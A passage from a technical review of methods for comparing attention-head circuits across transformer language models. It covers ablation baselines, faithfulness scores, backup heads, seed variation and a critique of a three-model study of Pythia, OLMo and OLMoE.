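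Ablating a single random set of heads can give a misleading baseline. Pythia 1B gets 4.05% of Xu's induction prompts right, but ablating one random set raised its accuracy to 36.05%. Eight further sets averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, and Xu could not explain the jump. For the three-model comparison, Xu used ten random draws and reported how many times larger the candidate heads' effect was than the random average. This ratio is unstable when the random effect is near zero. In OLMoE, ablating name-mover candidates lowered accuracy by 18 points, while ablating random heads lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. Xu gives the ratio as 34, but another ten draws could easily make it several times larger or smaller. The candidates' distance from the random average, about 3.4 standard deviations, is more informative.

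The control is weak in the first layer, where heads process the input for all later layers. Xu's five successor candidates in OLMo 1B are all in that layer. Ablating them caused a drop of 80.5 points, while ablating five random heads from the same layer caused an average drop of 57.5 points.

Beating random components is also an easy test to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits did better than every one of 100 random sets of connections. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used a stricter test. They extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models, then compared ablating each task's own circuit with ablating the other tasks' circuits. Ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage with one discovery method and 5.4 with another, and the conclusion held under mean ablation. Most of the components were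 MLP layers that many tasks share. So even if the IOI circuits of two models both pass the random control, the models may share only general-purpose components. Testing whether ablating the candidate heads also harms an unrelated task would help rule this out.

Li and Subramani also found that their two discovery methods disagree. Of all the components that either method selected for a task, only 23% on average were in both circuits. With one method, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. This is another reason to use the same discovery method on both models.

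### Running the circuit on its own

To test faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the candidate circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the formula

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is a measure such as logit difference, *C* the circuit running alone, *M* the full model, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for IOI is a simpler version that divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's.

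Miller and colleagues remeasured the same IOI circuit with small changes in method. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only outside the circuit's specified positions. Depending on the combination of methods, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which specifies both connections and positions, had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did.

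The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they averaged the percentages. They also found that the score varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual sentences.

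The same difficulty appears in later work. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit in Pythia-70m for one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence scored 3.48, and a circuit in a Gemma model for another kind scored 0.07.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit papers and found that no two used the same method. Published faithfulness scores for two models are therefore rarely comparable, and researchers have to measure both models again with the same method. A difference between the models is more credible if it also appears with a second method.

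### When an ablated head has a backup

Wang and colleagues discovered name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, but the model does almost as well without them because its backup heads take over. The ablation test alone would therefore make the name-movers seem almost unnecessary. If a second model had the same name-movers but no backups, ablating them would badly hurt its performance, and a researcher might conclude that only the second model uses this mechanism.

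Wang and colleagues guessed that backups form because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that layers compensate for one another even in models trained without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds straight to the correct token's logit. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token.

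Part of it comes from LayerNorm's rescaling, which enlarges every remaining contribution if ablation shrinks the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda write the change as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where *S* and *S′* are the scaling factors before and after ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct logit is 15, ΔDE is −0.5 and *S/S′* is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, although no other component has reacted. By their rough estimate, this repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect. A model without LayerNorm has no such cushion, and ablating the same head should do more damage there. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the scale most, or freezing LayerNorm during the ablation.

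Later components also cancel part of what earlier ones write. If an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that this cancellation already happens in the intact model, and that all seven IOI heads that fit its account partly cancel earlier components' output in this way.

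Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer partly reverses the output of the one before it in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. They also showed that the reversal grows with the previous layer's output. A head in Llama 3 might therefore seem less important than an identical head in GPT-2.

The remedy is to measure the remaining heads again after the first ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's heads by how much more they matter once the main name-movers are gone. A known backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time after the main name-movers are removed, compared with 60% in the intact model, which is barely better than chance. If a model fails only when both groups are missing, it has the mechanism and a backup for it. Rushing and Nanda's informal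 impression is that other heads don't compensate in this way for the loss of induction and previous-token heads, so ablation may be a fairer test for induction than for name-moving.

### Separating the modification from the fine-tuning

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025) removed LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model by fine-tuning, which increased GPT-2 XL's loss by only 0.03. A model made this way has no LayerNorm and has also had more training than the original, so comparing it only with the original cannot show which of these differences changed a circuit.

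Comparing GPT-2 with a LayerNorm-free version requires a third model as a control, a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same data for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. Suppose a name-mover head's copy score is 95% in the original and 80% in the LayerNorm-free model. If the score is also 80% in the control, further training explains the drop, but if it is still 95%, removing LayerNorm explains it.

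Further training may change little. Xu followed a 124-million-parameter model as its training moved from one collection of web text to another, and the same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after. But the second phase was short and the texts were similar. Removing LayerNorm also forces the remaining weights to adapt to its absence, which ordinary fine-tuning does not. With an ordinary fine-tuned model as the control, researchers can't tell whether a change comes from this adaptation or from the lack of LayerNorm itself. To separate the two, they would need a model trained without LayerNorm from the start.

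## Measuring how much ordinary transformers differ among themselves

A difference between a modified model and GPT-2 small is weak evidence about the modification if ordinary transformers differ from one another by as much. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted how many attention heads it takes to carry the answer in the IOI task. GPT-2 small needed three, while five other models with the same basic architecture needed two each. If a model with sparse weights also needed two, a researcher who compared it only with GPT-2 small might conclude that sparsity shrinks the circuit.

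Before testing a modified model, researchers need to know how much a mechanism in ordinary transformers varies with model size, training time and random seed. The main studies from 2022 to 2024 compare sizes and stages of training, usually with one training run per model. They show which kinds of attention heads recur, but they can't separate the effect of size from chance. Work from 2026 separates the two better by training the same design many times.

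### Induction heads from two layers to forty

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, each from a single training run. Some were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLP layers. Others were a full-scale series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and a few had the architectural change described earlier. Every model with more than one layer formed induction heads within the first few billion tokens of training.

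In the same period the models became much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stayed near there for the rest of training, in tiny models as well as the largest. Models with the same score may still use different mechanisms. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, so their loss is already lower at the 50th token, and a further drop of 0.4 is probably harder to achieve.

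The causal evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, none of them in the full-scale series. In small attention-only models, almost all of the gain from context came from induction heads. Ablating induction heads also reduced the gain in small models with MLP layers, but that result is harder to interpret because MLP layers may process a head's output. In one six-layer model, ablating one of the induction heads increased the gain.

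For the large models, the only evidence is that induction heads form at about the same time as the improvement. The timing is less precise than for the small models, since Olsson and colleagues had about 15 snapshots of each large model and 200 of each small one. They point out that something else could cause both changes, such as a general ability to combine the work of several layers. Models that shared a dataset also read its texts in the same order, which may have made their timing more similar than it would be across independent runs. The small models showed the same change when trained only on books, so the particular data cannot be the whole explanation.

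Induction heads in large models also do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passes the test on random tokens also attends to the matching word in a sentence's translation. When given lines that each belong to one of four categories, another head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Heads in a two-layer model and a forty-layer model can both meet the definition of an induction head and still contribute to very different behaviour.

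They may not even find their target in the same way. In the mechanism described at the start, a previous-token head leaves a note at each position about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2:

1. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position.
2. The induction head shifts this position forward by one and attends there.

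Both mechanisms produce the same attention pattern and the same output, so the standard test cannot distinguish them. If a modified model's induction heads did not depend on previous-token heads, that alone would not set it apart from ordinary transformers.

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, looked for induction in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B without identifying heads. Luick gave each model a sequence of 64 random tokens repeated once, shrank one token's starting vector by a few percent, and recorded which later positions changed. If the model performs induction, the change should peak 63 places later, where the model predicts the altered token's second occurrence. All three models showed this peak.

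In early layers, the response was strongest 64 places later, at the second occurrence itself. The peak moved from 64 to 63 smoothly over the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and in the second half of Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.2-3B, it moved back and forth several times before settling. All three models show the behaviour, but it develops differently across their layers. With only one model of each kind, the differences could come from design, data, size or chance.

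### Successor heads in three model families

The evidence for successor heads covers more varied models. Gould and colleagues found heads that pass their weight-based test in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, which come from different developers and have different training data. Whether these heads also work the same way internally depends on whether they share the last-digit features, or "mod-10 features", which Gould and colleagues studied in most detail in one head of Pythia-1.4B.

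Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned features, on the first MLP layer's output for number tokens. For each number, they then found the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. On average, 58.5% of the numbers ending in a given digit shared the same most important feature. When they passed one of these features through the successor head alone, the output favoured numbers ending in the next digit.

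Autoencoders can produce artefacts, so the researchers checked the result in two other ways. They trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from number tokens, and it also gave the right position for 94 of 102 tokens from other series, such as months. They also found individual neurons that respond periodically as numbers increase, most often with a period of ten.

If the same features serve numbers and months, the model should store an item's position separately from the series it belongs to:

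$$\text{representation of item } i \text{ in series } s \approx v_i + v_s$$

Gould and colleagues tested this by combining the position part of one token with the series part of another. For example, combining the position part of the Roman numeral IV with the series part of "Monday" gave "Thursday". The method worked for all Roman numerals up to XII except I, V and X, which are also letters, even though the training examples included no Roman numerals. However, the successor head did not always map these combined vectors to the right next item, so the account of what information the head uses is incomplete even in this model. Gould and colleagues report similar number representations in other models, which makes a shared algorithm plausible, but the evidence for a shared head function is considerably stronger.

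### Size and training time in Pythia

EleutherAI's Pythia suite is useful for comparing sizes because its models have the same training data and very similar designs. Each also has 154 saved checkpoints, covering 300 billion tokens of training. Tigges and colleagues used it to follow four tasks:

| Task | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
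| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | A number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

They measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion. All but the smallest model ended up performing similarly on these simple tasks. The relevant heads also appeared at similar points in training, with name-movers forming after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that heads that may help with ambiguous words also appear at comparable times in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M.

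Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its function late in training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it. Task performance stayed level throughout, so other heads must have compensated.

Tigges and colleagues scored three steps of the IOI circuit to test whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. Each score is the effect of the heads they had identified for a step divided by the effect of all heads that could influence that step. The first step is the direct contribution of name-movers and copy-suppression heads to the output. Copy-suppression heads, which include the negative heads discussed above, lower the logits of earlier tokens that the model is already likely to predict. The second step is the influence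 of S-inhibition heads on the name-movers, and the third is the influence of induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition heads.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the first step. They stayed fairly level after the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed function. Unlike the larger models, the 160M model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, so it relied on induction heads to detect the repeated name.

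This is good evidence that the main stages persist, but the scoring is fairly lenient. A score of 50% means that unclassified heads produce half of a step's effect. In the third step, any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score counted as identified. The third step's score also combines the two kinds of head, so it could stay the same even if a model switched from one kind to the other.

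Larger models also had circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models spread the same role over more heads instead of giving each head a narrower one. A claim that a modification makes circuits smaller therefore needs to be tested against a standard model of the same size.

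### GPT-2 medium and Chinchilla

Merullo and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with GPT-2 medium and found the same kinds of IOI heads in both, but a negative head that hurts the answer in one and helps it in the other. OpenAI released only one training run of each size, so this difference may have nothing to do with size. Most of this early work has the same limitation. Training GPT-2 small again with several seeds would help. If some of those runs had a negative head that attends to the repeated name, chance would be enough to explain the difference.

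Merullo and colleagues also found a resemblance between GPT-2 medium and a much larger model. In the colour task, three heads pass information to the name-movers. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by choosing among the three colours at random. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%. They called the original three "content gatherer" heads, after heads that Lieberum and colleagues (2023) had described in DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model roughly 200 times as large as GPT-2 medium. They describe the resemblance as qualitative. It suggests that a similar step exists at both sizes but does not establish that the two circuits match.

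### Training the same design again

He and colleagues measured the effect of the random seed directly. They used pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and so have opposite answers. They ran the model on one prompt but gave a set *S* of heads, at the last token, the outputs they have on the other prompt. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers the other prompt's answer. If μ(*S*) is the share of pairs on which it succeeds, the circuit size is the smallest number of heads that succeeds more often than a threshold τ:

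$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu(S) > \tau\,\}$$

He and colleagues tested every head individually, every pair of heads, and all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small and the five other models mentioned at the start of this section. All six models got between 98.9% and 99.8% of prompts right. At a threshold of 90%, exactly one pair was enough in each of the five other models, but no pair was enough in GPT-2 small. The five agree closely with one another, and GPT-2 small's larger circuit may not be due to chance, because its training data and its scaling of attention scores differ from theirs.

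Ten training runs of Pythia-160M are a cleaner test, since they differ only in the seeds for the initial weights and the order of the data. All ten got between 91% and 99% of the IOI prompts right, but their circuits varied more than those of the five GPT-2-style models:

| Heads needed at the 90% threshold | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest set found) | 1 |

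In one run, a single head was enough to carry the answer on 99.4% of prompts, while in another the best head managed only 23.6%. The smallest sets found had two to four heads on subject-verb agreement and pronoun gender, but no set of fewer than twelve heads was enough on induction.

The number also changed within a single training run. He and colleagues followed the original Pythia-160M, the model in which Tigges and colleagues had seen name-movers appear and disappear. From step 20,000 of 143,000 onward, its accuracy on IOI stayed between 94% and 100%. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set grew from one head to five, with many reversals.

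The ten runs vary widely in how concentrated the computation is among heads, but these results do not show that the runs use different algorithms. He and colleagues count heads without classifying them, and both S-inhibition heads and name-movers write at the last token. A run that needs one head may have a single dominant S-inhibition head, while another run splits the same function among three. Tigges and colleagues found level step scores in the original run, which fits this reading.

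Some of the apparent variation also comes from counting heads against a 90% threshold. A change in a set's success rate from 89.9% to 90.1% can alter the circuit size by a whole head. Sampling error adds to the variation. When a given number of heads fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts still indicated that it was enough 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. The success rate of the best set of each size is more informative for comparing models than a single count.

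He and colleagues also tested seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, recalling a country's capital takes three heads in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, two in the 1.5-billion and three in the 3-billion, although all three models are at least 99.9% accurate. By this measure, circuit size does not rise steadily with model size. However, each model comes from a single training run, and a difference of one head is small compared with the spread among the Pythia-160M seeds.

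### Which heads and layers vary most

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention patterns across seeds for all heads, whatever their function. They trained 50 copies of each model with two, four or eight layers and five copies of each version of GPT-2 small, in 26 configurations altogether. Head numbers are arbitrary, so they matched each head *h* in one model to the most similar head in the same layer of each other model, and averaged the results:

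$$\text{stability}(h) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n} \max_{j}\; \overline{\cos}\big(A_h,\, A_j^{(n)}\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of copies, $A_h$ is the head's table of attention weights, $A_j^{(n)}$ is the table for head *j* in copy *n*, and the bar denotes an average over prompts. A score of 1 means each of the other copies contains a head with an identical pattern.

In a typical eight-layer model, the average stability score was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads, in the eighth and ninth of its twelve layers, fall within this range. Stability also decreased sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so comparisons between models need prompts of equal length.

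The low scores in the middle layers may partly reflect differences among the heads there, rather than less consistent training. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while those in middle layers are more distinctive. A good match is easier to find among many similar heads. The score also compares only where heads attend, and two heads with the same attention pattern can write different things, as negative heads and name-movers do in GPT-2 small.

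Replacing Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step, made heads in the deeper models noticeably more consistent and left the models' predictions about equally good. If a modified model and its standard counterpart were trained with different optimisers, some of the difference between their heads could come from the optimisers.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. They used a different similarity measure for the stream, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but the result makes sense because different combinations of head outputs can add up to the same total.

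Other seed comparisons also show that models agree in broad outline but vary in detail. In small models trained to perform in-context learning, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that the main results about the parts of the induction circuit held for five initial seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four small language models, with smaller differences that remain unexplained.

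Even the outputs of models that differ only in seed do not match exactly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of such models during training. The probabilities became more alike early on, then moved apart, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did, so very small models are a poor guide to how much variation to expect among larger ones. The probabilities were also more alike for common words and function words than for rare words and content words.

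### What is stable at each level of sameness

The table applies these results to the kinds of sameness described earlier. Its last column lists differences from GPT-2 small that would be unremarkable in a modified model, because ordinary models already show the same differences or very similar ones.

| Kind of sameness | How stable it is among ordinary models | An unremarkable difference |
|---|---|---|
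| Outputs | Similar accuracy on simple tasks, but different probabilities, especially for rare words | Slightly different predictions for a rare name |
| Head positions | Unstable, even within one training run | Name-movers in other layers |
| Attention patterns | High in the first layers, lower in the middle | A middle-layer head with no close match |
| Causal role | Stable for name-movers, but not for negative heads | A negative head that helps the answer |
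| Steps in order | The main IOI stages recur in GPT-2 and Pythia, with some substitutions | No duplicate-token heads |
| Abstract algorithm | One description of IOI fits both families, despite their low congruity score | None known for IOI |
| Share of the work | Very unstable | One head doing what three do in GPT-2 small |

A modified model would stand out from ordinary transformers if it solved IOI without anything that works like an S-inhibition head, or if it did not discard the repeated name at all. Finding its name-mover in layer 5, or finding only one, would be little evidence that its circuit is unusual.

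For measures that vary continuously, such as the success rate of the best single head, researchers can calculate how many standard models they need. Suppose the modification has no effect, so that the modified model is in effect one more standard run. The chance that it still falls outside the range of *n* standard runs is

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

because any of the *n* + 1 models is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. With one standard model the chance is 100%, which is why a comparison with GPT-2 small alone always finds a difference. With ten it is 18%, and getting it down to 5% takes 39. Training several modified models is more efficient. If five modified models all score higher, or all score lower, than five standard ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 2 in 252, or less than 1%.

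This calculation applies to models trained from scratch. A LayerNorm-free model made by fine-tuning GPT-2 starts with GPT-2's heads, so it should differ from GPT-2 much less than a model trained from a new seed would. A difference well within the range seen across seeds could still come from removing LayerNorm, so the right baseline is the fine-tuned control described earlier, preferably from several fine-tuning runs.

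## Comparing ordinary transformers of different design

Models in one family share most of their design and often their training data, so a circuit that recurs within a family may still be missing outside it. In 2026 several researchers compared models from different developers, with different attention layouts, expert layers or training data. They report larger differences than Tigges and colleagues had found within Pythia. But the models in each comparison differ in several ways at once, and some of the reported differences depend on which heads the researchers ablated and how they counted them.

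### Xu's protocol

The widest comparison covers three models that each use about one billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B has dense layers and 128 attention heads. OLMo 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, is also dense but has 256 heads. OLMoE 1B-7B has 256 heads and a mixture of experts, with eight of 64 experts active for each token. Xu tested all three on IOI, greater-than, continuing series such as days and months, and variable binding, where a text like "Anna lives in Rome. Paul lives in Oslo. Anna lives in" should continue with "Rome".

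The protocol has four steps:

1. Choose candidate heads by attention pattern alone. For IOI, the name-mover candidates are the five heads that most favour "Mary" over "John" at the end of the sentence. The S-inhibition candidates are the five that attend most to "John", provided they give him at least twice as much attention as "Mary". Previous-token and induction heads have to pass fixed thresholds on random tokens.
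2. Ablate each group by replacing its outputs with their average over the prompts.
3. Ablate equally many random heads from the same layers, in ten separate draws.
4. Call the group that does the most damage the primary cause, if it does at least three times as much as random heads.

The table gives the change in IOI accuracy in percentage points, with the average for random heads in brackets where Xu lists ten draws.

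| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B (starts at 90.4%) | OLMo 1B (87.8%) | OLMoE 1B-7B (58.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover candidates | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

The primary group is the previous-token heads in Pythia, the S-inhibition heads in OLMo and the name-movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the models solve the same task in three different ways, and that it makes little sense to look for a single circuit behind a capability in models of this size.

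### Three circuits or one circuit with different backups

In GPT-2 small, these four groups are successive stages of a single circuit, and the damage from losing a stage depends largely on its backups. Xu lists the name-movers as the primary cause in GPT-2 small, but they would fail the ablation test because of their backups. Models with different primary groups could therefore still use the same steps and differ in their backups.

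Pythia 1B shows this kind of redundancy. Removing its name-mover candidates raises accuracy by 7 points, about one standard deviation from the random average, and Xu classes them as bystanders that read off an answer computed earlier. But removing them together with the S-inhibition candidates lowers accuracy by 53 points, twice the sum of their separate effects. The logit difference falls from 4.00 to −0.47, so "John" now gets the higher logit. The name-movers apparently have an effect that appears only when the S-inhibition heads are missing.

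The previous-token result is harder to explain by backup heads. The previous-token heads seem indispensable in Pythia, yet removing the induction heads that should use their output lowers accuracy by only one point. The previous-token heads probably serve some other part of the computation. Not every task needs that part, since removing the same heads leaves Pythia's accuracy on greater-than unchanged. Xu reports the 82-point drop only as a loss of accuracy, so the ablated model might still give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" while giving some other word a higher probability than either.

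The label "S-inhibition" is also doubtful. Xu describes OLMo's S-inhibition heads as reading "John" and lowering its logit, but in GPT-2 medium the negative head does this, not the S-inhibition heads. Both kinds of head attend to "John", so the attention test cannot distinguish them.

Three of OLMoE's five S-inhibition candidates are in layer 13, after all its name-mover candidates, which are in layers 9 to 12. Those three heads therefore cannot influence the name-mover candidates, and more likely lower the logit of "John" directly. That would fit the earlier finding that ablating the group shrinks OLMoE's logit difference but hardly affects accuracy. In OLMo, the strongest S-inhibition candidate comes too late to influence four of the five name-mover candidates.

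### The twelve cells

This table gives the group that Xu treats as most important for each of four tasks in each of three models, with the change in accuracy.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | Heads attending to the start year, −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
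| Successor | Heads attending to the current item, −38; previous-token, −28 | Heads attending to the current item, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Heads attending to the city, +37 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Xu's main result, that no two combinations of model and task have the same primary group with a similar effect, is weaker than it seems. Nobody expects one model to use the same heads for IOI and greater-than, so the comparisons that matter are between models on the same task. In variable binding, OLMo and OLMoE both rely most on previous-token heads, and their drops of 32 and 38 points are better described as agreement.

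The models may also agree on the greater-than task. In OLMo, ablating the heads that attend to the start year barely changes accuracy but lowers the logit difference by 1.98. In OLMoE, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 2.33, slightly more than the 2.21 for previous-token heads. Ablating start-year heads therefore lowers the logit difference most in OLMoE, as it does in Pythia.

Xu sorts the outcomes of these ablations into five categories:

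- **Primary cause:** the group does more damage than any other and at least three times as much as random heads.
- **Secondary cause:** it does substantial damage, usually 10 points or more, but another group does more. Pythia's S-inhibition candidates on IOI are an example.
- **Correlate:** the heads have the expected attention pattern, but the model does about as well without them.
- **Interferer:** the model does better without them.
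- **Null:** the effect is within about one standard deviation of the random average.

Only Pythia has heads that clearly interfere with the task. Ablating the five heads that seemed to look up the right city raised its accuracy on variable binding from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, and Xu suggests that their output competes with the answer. Excluding such heads from the selection gave a different group of five, and ablating those lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where most heads attend mainly to the first token and some of them also help with the task. Ablating heads one at a time worked better in both models because it separates the heads that help from those that interfere.

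### The successor results and layer 0

For the successor task, Xu chose heads that attend from the last item to itself. OLMo's five candidates are all in layer 0, the first layer, and removing them lowers its accuracy from 80.5% to zero. But as described earlier, removing random heads from that layer also does great damage. Removing the candidates does only 1.4 times as much damage, below Xu's threshold of three.

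The results for the other two models are no better. Pythia's candidates produce a drop of 38 points, compared with 21.0 for random heads with a standard deviation of 29.5, so this is a null result by Xu's definition. OLMoE's candidates produce a drop of 2 points, compared with 21.3 for random heads. Xu acknowledges the problem with layer 0 and treats the previous-token results as more reliable.

The row also provides little evidence about whether all three models contain successor heads, although it shows that they respond differently to these ablations. Gould and colleagues' test feeds the output of the first MLP layer into a head. OLMo's five candidates are all in layer 0, where heads run before that output is available, so none of them can be a successor head in Gould and colleagues' sense. Applying the weight-based test to all three models would be more informative.

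### Whether expert layers change the circuits

Previous-token heads are the primary group of heads in OLMoE on three of the four tasks. Xu proposes that circuits in mixture-of-experts models are based on these heads, perhaps because sparse experts need a stable way to route information by position.

Xu calls this a starting hypothesis, and the evidence is weaker than three tasks out of four suggests. On greater-than, the previous-token heads have the larger effect, 6.0 points against 4.6, but eight of them were ablated and only five of the other heads. On variable binding, the dense OLMo shows the same pattern, so the task doesn't distinguish the designs. That leaves only the successor task as support, and its result comes from one model and one training run.

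The comparison between OLMo and OLMoE also does not isolate the effect of the experts. Xu describes both models as trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, which would mean they differ mainly in whether they have experts. But the developer's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists a different collection, Dolma, as OLMo's training data. OLMoE was also trained on more tokens, about 5.1 trillion compared with about 3.05 trillion for OLMo.

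The same confound affects a finding in Xu (2026), *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* In OLMo, the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, while in OLMoE it rose gradually. Xu attributes the smoother rise to OLMoE's experts, but the training data could also explain it. A fair test would be to train a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same text for the same number of tokens, with several seeds of each.

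### Induction in two heads or in eleven

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu ran the same three models on induction, this time replacing head outputs with zero. Each of the 2,000 prompts contains one pair of random tokens, then filler, then the first token of the pair again. The models rarely complete the pair, so counting prompts is more revealing than percentages:

| Model | Correct before ablation | Heads ablated | Correct after |
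|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 11 | 0 |

Xu concludes that OLMo concentrates induction in two highly specialised heads, while Pythia spreads it over six or more that also have other functions. Pythia may spread induction more widely than OLMo, but the evidence for its extra heads is the loss of five more correct answers out of 2,000, and OLMo had only 20 correct answers to begin with. The OLMoE result has some support from ordinary web text, where ablating its four heads reduced accuracy on repeated tokens 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads.

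The models are more alike in how their heads work together. When Xu ablated the previous-token heads, induction accuracy fell to zero in two dense models, Pythia and OLMo, and to 0.3% in OLMoE, a mixture of experts, as the previous-token mechanism predicts.

However, head counts based on attention patterns can miss part of a circuit. In OLMoE, one head in layer 3 attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and never behaves like an induction head. Xu found that ablating it lowers induction accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 for random heads. The previous-token mechanism does not need such a head, so OLMoE may find its targets partly in another way.

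The heads that make up the circuit also change during training, so comparing final models shows the circuits at only one point. All three models have induction heads early in training, but only about a third of the heads that appear in the first or final circuit appear in both. Some early induction heads later attend mainly to the first token and no longer matter. Others later attend to earlier copies of the current token, and OLMoE still depends on those.

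Each of the three models comes from a single training run, so the differences between them could also be due to chance. Xu trained the small codeword-retrieval model described earlier with six different seeds. The heads that Xu's method picked out were all in the first layer in one run and in the last three layers in the other five. If the seed alone can move a circuit that far in a small model, it might also change which group is primary in a larger one.

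### Shared key-value heads

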